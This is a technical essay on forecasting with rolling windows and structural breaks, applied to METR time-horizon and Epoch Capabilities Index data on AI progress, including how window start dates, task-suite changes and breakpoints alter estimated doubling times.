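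In simulations where nothing changed, the root mean squared error was 1 percent above the full sample's for averaging over all windows and 9 percent above for a 20-period rolling window, while monitoring matched the full sample. After the largest shift in the constant term, the error was 27 percent below the full sample's for averaging, 42 percent below for the 20-period window and 18 percent below for monitoring. Monitoring gained least because it reacts only after the test detects the break, and then slowly.

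Eklund and colleagues also forecast 94 British and 97 American quarterly series. The table gives each method's root mean squared error relative to the full sample, averaged over the series, with the value for the worst series in parentheses. Monitoring here takes 60 quarters to shift all the weight to the new model.

| Forecast period | Monitoring | Averaging | 40-quarter window | Exponential, γ = 0.95 |
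|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.984 (1.031) | 0.918 (1.265) | 0.957 (1.525) | 0.925 (1.229) |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.980 (1.025) | 0.903 (1.301) | 0.925 (1.511) | 0.914 (1.350) |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.005 (1.106) | 1.032 (1.291) | 1.033 (1.135) | 1.043 (1.440) |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.991 (1.054) | 0.987 (1.113) | 0.999 (1.284) | 0.987 (1.150) |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.991 (1.052) | 0.952 (1.113) | 1.002 (2.557) | 0.984 (2.384) |

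Averaging had the lowest mean error in both British periods, where the gains were largest. Tests on the full data found breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones. In the first American period, averaging was significantly worse than the full sample for 12 series and significantly better for none.

Averaging usually had a smaller worst error than the rolling window or exponential weights, but monitoring had the smallest in every period. Monitoring forecasts rarely differ much from the full-sample forecast, so they can neither gain nor lose much by this measure. Fast decay was the riskiest choice. On one American series, an average of three exponential forecasts, with γ of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, had an error almost 16 times that of the full-sample forecast. Eklund and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, but they prefer robust methods to monitoring and see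 averaging as a good compromise.

That preference depends on breaks being hard to detect. Pesaran and colleagues simulated series of 50 observations with a break in the mean five observations before the end. The table gives the MSFE relative to equal weights on all the data:

| Method | Break of 0.5s | Break of s | Break of 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break window, date estimated | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
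| Optimal weights, date and size estimated | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Average over windows | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Weights for a break at any date | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Weights for a break in the last quarter | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

After the small break, averaging forecast better than the full sample, while the post-break window forecast worse than both. After the largest break, the estimated break date was accurate enough for the post-break window to have less than half the MSFE of averaging. Averaging still included long windows full of pre-break data, even when the evidence against them was strong.

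Even rough knowledge of the break date can be useful. The method in the last row assumes only that the break occurred in the last quarter of the sample, excluding the final 2 percent, which is roughly the same as averaging over windows that start in that range. It did at least as well as the estimated post-break window for every break size in the table, without a test or a precise date. This advantage depends on the assumption being right, because confining the weights to the last quarter discards most of the useful data if nothing changed there.

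## AI capability series as forecasting data

The two most widely used series for tracking AI progress are the 50% time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI. Recent trend lines for each are fitted to only 10 to 13 AI models, fewer than the fifteen data points in earlier examples. The window methods described so far also work best when observations are evenly spaced, have independent errors and are all measured in the same way, and AI data meet none of these conditions.

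### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The calculation has three stages:

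1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate.
2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time.
3. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date.

The curve in the second stage is logistic:

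success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, the model succeeds on 70 percent of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50 percent at one-hour tasks and 30 percent at four-hour tasks. In the third stage, with base-2 logarithms and dates in months, the doubling time in months is one divided by the slope of the line.

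Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 argued that the logistic form almost guarantees a steady trend, because a new model that solves one more task will continue the line. The formula turns extra solved tasks into a longer horizon, but it doesn't determine how many months pass before a model solves them.

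The trend line is fitted to few models. In January 2026, METR released a revised task suite, TH1.1, and used it to re-estimate only 14 of 33 models, 11 of which had set records (*Time Horizon 1.1*). With so little data, even the shape of the trend is uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four curves that described the TH1.1 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

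### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Epoch AI notes that a benchmark, or fixed test for AI models, tends to saturate within one to three years. The best models then score near the maximum, and their scores no longer show which is better. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks. Many models have been tested on more than one of them, which makes it possible to compare how hard the benchmarks are.

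The Epoch AI formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50 percent on average when C equals D. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. For a model's score to go from 20 to 80 percent, its ECI must rise by about 35 points on WeirdML (α = 0.08) but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21).

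The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out 413 days apart, and the index rises by 20 points between them by definition. Misjudging either model would change every slope, in points per year, by the same factor. The ratio between the slopes of two windows would stay the same, so it is a safer guide to whether progress has sped up.

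In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to 10 earlier record-setters without this ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November.

### Windows in months or in models

A rolling window of twelve monthly observations always covers a year. AI companies release models at irregular intervals, so a forecaster must decide whether to fix the number of months or the number of models in the window. In Epoch AI's data, the gaps between record-setting reasoning models range from 16 to 104 days. The table shows three windows of five consecutive record-setters. The last column gives the standard error of each window's fitted slope relative to the first window's, assuming all scores are equally noisy.

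| Models in the window | Period | Days covered | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 464 | 1.0 |
| o1-mini to o3-pro | September 2024 to June 2025 | 271 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 | 2.7 |

As releases become more frequent, a window of five models covers less time and estimates the slope less precisely. A window fixed in months always covers the same length of time, but it contains fewer models when releases are less frequent. The twelve months from GPT-4's release contain only two record-setting models, while the twelve months up to the release of Claude Fable 5 contain nine.

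Irregular spacing also gives isolated models a large influence on the fitted trend. GPT-4 came out 352 days before the next record-setting model. A line fitted to all ten non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year. Leaving out GPT-4 increases the slope to 10.8 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. GPT-4's score is also one of the least certain in the series, with a 90 percent interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

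If the process changes with calendar time, it makes sense to set the window in months and then check how many models it contains and whether one of them largely determines the slope. It also makes sense to decay exponential weights by month. If the forecaster instead multiplies the weight by γ for each new model, a burst of releases greatly reduces the weight on older data even though little time has passed. In a backtest, forecasting "the next model" would mix lead times of two weeks and more than three months.

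### Keeping only the record-setters

Both trend lines use a frontier series, which keeps only models that set a new record when released. Before that filter applies, METR has already chosen which models to test, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which was released in April. A record-setting model missing from the end of the series affects estimates from short windows most.

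Small differences in score determine which models are included in the trend. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.6 on the ECI, with a 90 percent interval from 158.9 to 164.7. Epoch AI left it out of the trend because Claude Fable 5 had already scored 162.5. Thomas Kwa writes in a note for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 percent above the previous best, because the measurements are too imprecise.

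Selecting the highest score also favors scores with positive errors. Suppose several companies have equally capable models and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, roughly what the interval for Claude Opus 5 implies. The best of five scores will then be about two points too high on average, while a single score will be unbiased. If the number of leading companies rose from one to five during the window, the frontier would seem to rise by about two points without any progress, equivalent to nearly two months of growth at 14 points a year. This would distort the estimated trend more in a one-year window than in a three-year window.

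A frontier series also has no observations for periods when no model sets a record. When Epoch took its data on September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for twelve weeks. The extended trend line had by then reached about 165, almost three points above the best actual score, but the wait did not affect the fit. A slowdown would first appear as an absence of new points, so an estimate from a short window of record-setting models may not reflect it until the next record.

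The forecaster could instead record the best score available on the first of each month. The observations would then be evenly spaced and would include the months when no better model appeared. But each score, along with its measurement error, would be repeated every month until a better model appeared, so twelve observations might contain only four or five different scores.

### Ceilings

A test can measure a model's limits only if it includes tasks the model fails. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

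Near the ceiling of the task suite, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. In March 2026, Alexander Barry tested this for METR on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon was about 12 hours. Barry replaced all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

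A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. When Barry removed the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from removing a handful of long research tasks on which it had done unusually well.

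The listed lengths of the longest tasks are probably also too high. Barry estimates that 80 percent of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true human time. With errors that large, many tasks are listed among the longest because experts overestimated them. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, though Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

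These problems weaken the case for a short window because they affect the newest models most, and a short window relies on those models. In Pesaran and Timmermann's formula, old observations are more useful when recent ones are noisier. The forecaster can treat a reading above the ceiling as "at least 16 hours" instead of an exact number. The forecaster can also end the window at the last reliable measurement, but this makes the forecast lead longer.

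METR has since added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, Newsroom America reported in November (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### When the test changes

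Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but a new set of tasks can also change the measured trend when no model has changed. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The table shows some of the 50% time horizons before and after:

| Model | Old suite, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
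| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. A line through just these two models would have a doubling time of 5.2 months on the old suite and 3.6 months on the new one. For all models since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

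A series that joins old and new measurements can create an apparent break. METR did not re-estimate the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its long-run trend uses old values for those models and new values from GPT-4 onward. If the new task suite would also have lowered GPT-3.5's horizon, the combined series understates growth up to GPT-4. A break test could then find an acceleration in 2023 that came from changing the tasks. A window that starts with GPT-4 avoids mixing the two sets of measurements but loses four years of data.

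Even with a fixed set of tasks, equal steps in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting task difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of rising linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

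A steady rise in ability would thus produce a burst of growth as the best models passed through this range, followed by slower growth. A forecaster could mistake this for two structural breaks. However, METR's published trend may be less distorted. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the estimates, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption seems to make its horizons behave more like a measure of ability than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the pattern may not hold for longer tasks, so another extension of the suite could change the trend's slope.

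Epoch AI also revised its statistical method in 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The earlier intervals came from recalculating the index on resampled data. The new method estimates a joint probability distribution for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The anchor models are still fixed at 130 and 150 with no uncertainty, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

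The revised method can't use scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1 and 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement values affects the results. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9 percent puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent puts it only 22 points above. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

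Because of such revisions, a backtest should use the scores that were public on each past date. Today's scores for older models are based on tasks and methods that did not exist then. Before comparing windows, the forecaster should also refit the forecasting model on each window, using the same version of the data for all of them.

### Errors that models share

METR tests all its models on largely the same tasks with the same human times, so an error in a task's human time affects every model tested on it. Kwa puts the usual error in a 50% time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, but notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' estimates share part of this error.

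An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time. METR treats its human times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for both problems in several ways. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

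This result makes the doubling time more trustworthy than any single horizon, but it doesn't apply to every bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of the best models would be too low. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias and notes that it could change the doubling time. The longest tasks are the main concern, because METR has human times for only 5 of the 31.

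An error that depends on task length biases the estimated doubling time more in a short window. Suppose the longest tasks in a window actually take half as long as METR estimates, while its estimates for the shortest tasks are correct. If horizons grew by three doublings, METR would measure four, and the doubling time would look 25 percent too short. If they grew by thirteen doublings, about the range of task lengths in METR's original suite, the same error would make the doubling time look only 7 percent too short. METR's Kwa accordingly trusts the long-run trend but warns that missing human completion times could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

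Shared errors also mean that the number of models overstates the amount of evidence. Repeated attempts by the same model at a task are correlated too. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent, so later attempts often add little information to the first.

Models released close together tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and the errors they share are the between-model errors that matter for a slope. Suppose ten evenly spaced models have errors with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbors, 0.25 between models two places apart, and so on. The variance of the slope is then about 1.9 times what it would be with independent errors. Four independent models spread over the same period would give almost the same precision.

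In this example, using twenty models from the same period instead of ten would raise the correlation between neighbors to about 0.72 and would not make the slope estimate more precise. Going twice as far back with the original spacing would reduce the variance of the slope estimate by a factor of about six, provided the pace of progress had not changed over that longer period.

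## How the starting date changes the measured pace of AI progress

In January 2026, METR fitted a trend line to its 50% time horizons for windows starting in three different years. The doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models from 2023 on, and 89 days for models from 2024 on. With a doubling time of D days, a quantity grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year:

| Window starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, one year later |
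|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Each later starting date raises the measured pace by about half. The choice of task suite matters less. Switching from the old suite to TH1.1 raised the pace by about a quarter in the two shorter windows and left it unchanged in the longest.

The difference between the last two windows comes largely from a flat stretch after GPT-4. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, has one of about 5 minutes, which is half a doubling. Over the next eighteen months the record rose to 320 minutes, or six doublings at about 93 days each. A window that starts in 2023 averages the flat stretch with the steep one, while a window that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the flat stretch.

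METR gives a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days for the window from 2023, and 89 days lies outside it. The interval reflects how much the estimate would change with a new draw of tasks, but not the uncertainty about where to start the window. METR gives no interval for the window from 2024. That window holds at most nine record-setting models, because two of the eleven that METR re-estimated are versions of GPT-4 from 2023.

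Published accounts often omit the starting date. METR describes its original plot as showing a doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America, summarizing a magazine article, gives four months for the same plot, which is close to the result for the window starting in 2023. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives roughly three months and specifies a 2024 start. All three figures describe the same series, but a reader who saw them in that order might conclude that progress had more than doubled in speed. A doubling time is informative only when reported with its starting date, the reason for choosing that date and the number of models behind the estimate.

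Forecasters have also used windows of a single year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the long run, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than before. Each one-year window contains only a handful of models.

### What METR measured later in 2026

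New measurements could in principle show which window gave the best guide. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's measured horizon, the three doubling times imply 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours by that date. METR measured about 12 hours, above all three, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains every one of them. At an 80 percent success rate the model was on trend or slightly below it, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

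In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had based a forecast mainly on the long window. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Starting from Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon, the shorter windows' doubling times of 131 and 89 days give about 45 and 124 hours by the same date, both above the 80th percentile. Within two months, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

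Models then reached the 16-hour ceiling of METR's test. Starting from Opus 4.5, time horizons would reach that ceiling in April 2026 if they doubled every 89 days, in June if they doubled every 131 days, and at the start of October if they doubled every 196 days. This means the test could distinguish between the two shorter windows' forecasts only briefly.

In their November 20 update, which covers public models and adds much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth in a year. This falls between the estimates of 131 and 89 days from METR's two shorter January windows, so progress appears to have sped up or slowed down depending on which estimate is used for comparison. These comparisons are sound only if the windows start on the same date, and even then the new tasks may account for part of the difference.

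### Splitting the ECI by date or by type of model

Epoch AI looked for the date at which the trend in its Epoch Capabilities Index changed. It found that the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The same analysis found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis separates models by type instead of by date, with one line rising 14 points a year for reasoning models and another rising 6 for the rest. The lines overlap in time, as five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is on the slower line, but a split at April 2024 would put every model released after that date in the faster period.

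The two splits that Epoch AI compared in its April 2026 report also treat jumps differently. The split by type fits two independent lines, so the level can jump when reasoning models arrive. With a fitted breakpoint, the lines have to meet, so only the slope can change. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. If the lines have to meet, the fit must account for that jump by starting the steep part earlier.

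Epoch's September data show the effect. Eighteen models set an overall record between March 2023 and June 2026, five without reasoning and then thirteen with it. The table gives three ways of fitting two lines to their scores. The last column is the root mean squared gap between the scores and the lines.

| Fit | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
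| Lines meet in April 2024 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 7.5 times | 1.4 points |
| Lines meet in September 2024 | 7.4 | 16.8 | 2.3 times | 2.3 points |
| Separate lines, split in September 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 times | 1.0 points |

Separate lines before and after the break fit best. If the lines must meet, a break in April 2024 fits much better than one in September, although no reasoning model existed in April. April isn't a firm estimate either, because the best fit with joined lines puts only GPT-4 before the break. A line can always be tilted to pass through a single point, so any date in the eleven months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fits equally well. Epoch's earlier analysis avoided this problem by extending the index back to December 2021, though Epoch cautioned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

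The pace after the break is between 14 and 17 points a year in all three fits, while the speed-up ranges from 2.3 to 7.5 times. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the slow early pace, rests on five models. A forecaster who only needs the current pace can largely ignore this problem. Single lines fitted to the same series, with different starting dates, give similar results:

| Window starts with | Date | Models | Points a year |
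|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 18 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 17 | 15.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 5 | 16.7 |

A line fitted to the full window has almost the same slope as one fitted to the reasoning models alone, but its slope averages slow growth, a jump and fast growth. The scores are 3 points from the full-window line on average, compared with about 1 point for the reasoning-model line.

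Epoch's reason for starting in September 2024 is a known change in how companies built models. However, Epoch had already found an acceleration in the data before it separated reasoning models from other models, so the choice was not independent of the data. The split will also not help with a future change, because Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. For recent data, the rule only fixes the start of the window.

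### Two breakpoints one release apart

The most extreme case comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included an analysis of the company's own version of the ECI, often called the AECI. It adds internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic measured how much the trend had steepened, placing the breakpoint at different releases. Forecasting AI Futures reports two of the results:

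| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The earlier pace hardly depends on the breakpoint, since it is estimated from years of data. The later pace more than doubles when the breakpoint moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Two models extended Anthropic's frontier after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the later breakpoint leaves only Mythos Preview, which came 61 days after Opus 4.6.

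Over such a short period, small errors in a score change the slope a lot. One extra point on Mythos Preview's score would add six points a year to a slope measured between it and Opus 4.6, but less than three to the slope of a line through all three models. The slope also depends on the release date. A slope of 67.4 points a year is a rise of 11.3 points in 61 days. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the speed-up 2.9 times.

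Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. A frontier series leaves Opus 4.7 out, although it is evidence about whether Anthropic's models in general had started improving faster. Mythos Preview could have been an unusually good model rather than the start of a steeper trend. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the change in slope would continue.

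The two ratios lead to very different forecasts. Forecasting AI Futures started with a three-month doubling time for time horizons and divided it by each ratio, which gives doubling times of about 1.6 and 0.7 months. Over the seven months it counted as left in 2026, time horizons would grow about 20-fold at the first rate and about 1,000-fold at the second. The article presented very fast growth as a possibility to think through and described Mythos Preview as a likely outlier.

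### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal records. On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the speed-up was about two on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

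This estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that including recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Outsiders can't check those models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

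When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

In Epoch's public scores, the measured industry-wide speed-up depends on where the baseline starts. The slope is 16.5 points a year for the ten models that set records from April 2024 to October 2025, and 17.4 for the six that set records from then to June 2026, a speed-up by a factor of only 1.05. If the baseline starts with o1-mini in September 2024, its slope falls to 12.7 and the speed-up rises to a factor of 1.4. The longer baseline is steeper because it includes the jump to reasoning models.

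### One speed-up or two

Together, the two dates suggest that AI progress doubled in speed in 2024 and again in late 2025. In a post written after METR's report, nostalgebraist argues instead that two companies each sped up once, by about a factor of two, and that the industry's frontier did not speed up fourfold (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). OpenAI sped up in 2024 and came to dominate the frontier, so its break looked like an industry-wide one. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025 but none in 2024. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up could be the same gain from training models to reason, arriving a year later.

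Public scores offer some support. The record score among Anthropic's models rose by 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Over the next five records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times the earlier rate. Adding only Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November, and skipping the models in between raises the ratio to about 1.9.

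OpenAI's trend is less clear because the data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist says of Anthropic's scores. OpenAI's record scores rose by 12.6 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025 and by 18.6 points a year afterwards, but the later slope comes from four models in 133 days. If the fit also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026 and which scored slightly below the company's best, the later slope drops to 12.0 and the apparent second speed-up disappears.

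METR's explanation is partly compatible with this view, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also guesses AI assistance now accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and that its staff are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted material. Readers therefore can't tell from the public series whether the cause was a late arrival of reasoning methods or AI-driven research. The difference matters for forecasting because a one-time gain should leave the trend straight at its new slope, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep making the trend steeper.

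### A jump or a steeper line

A third reading is that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old pace. A jump can look like a faster trend. If scores are spread evenly over a window of length L and jump by J at a fraction f of the way through, the fitted slope rises by

6·J·f·(1 − f)/L

A one-time jump raises the measured slope most when it falls in the middle of the window. Forecasting AI Futures estimated from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6. Ordinary progress over two months explains about 2.6 of these points, which leaves a jump of 5.4. The jump came in April 2026, in the middle of the year that METR studied, so it would add about 8 points a year to the slope. An unchanged underlying pace of 15.5 points a year would then appear to be 23.6, or about 1.5 times as fast.

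After a jump alone, later models should lie on a line parallel to the old trend line, whereas after a change of slope they should keep moving further from it. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule out a jump alone because they continue to rise too fast.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agrees that METR has answered the claim that there was only a jump. But a jump combined with a smaller change of slope also matches METR's chart well. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the model to affect Anthropic's research before the slope changes makes it 1.69 times.

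A series that switches between Opus models and the larger Mythos models mixes progress with a change in size. According to dprkay, recent Opus models alone improve by 34.8 points a year and Mythos models by 27 to 29. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. One explanation is that Anthropic is using Mythos models to train Opus models, which would let the Opus trend catch up and then flatten. dprkay says the pattern may also be noise.

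This dispute has a modest effect on a one-year forecast because both readings start from today's scores. If the earlier pace was 15.5 points a year, a 1.9-fold speed-up implies a rise of 29 points and a 1.63-fold speed-up implies a rise of 25. The 4-point difference is about twice the standard error of a single public score. Using the old slope would lower the forecast by 10 to 14 points.

### When a policy depends on the baseline

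The choice of baseline matters for safety policy as well as forecasting. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's risk report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

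When the estimated speedup is this close to two, the definition of a "sustained" rate can determine whether it reaches two. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's frontier rose at 17 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at 8.6 points a year from then to September 2025. A current pace of 25 points a year would be 1.4 times the first rate, 2.9 times the second, and 1.9 times the rate over the whole period from Claude 3 Opus on.

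## Backtests of AI trend forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress depend on the starting date and the shape of the curve, and a backtest can show which choices would have worked in the past. In April 2026, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to compare eight curves on four measures of capability.

### Eight curves and four measures

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two itself, one from several math benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, where models write machine-learning code. The table lists the curves, with y for the score and t for time:

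| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | A new pace without a jump |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | A slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A steadily rising pace |
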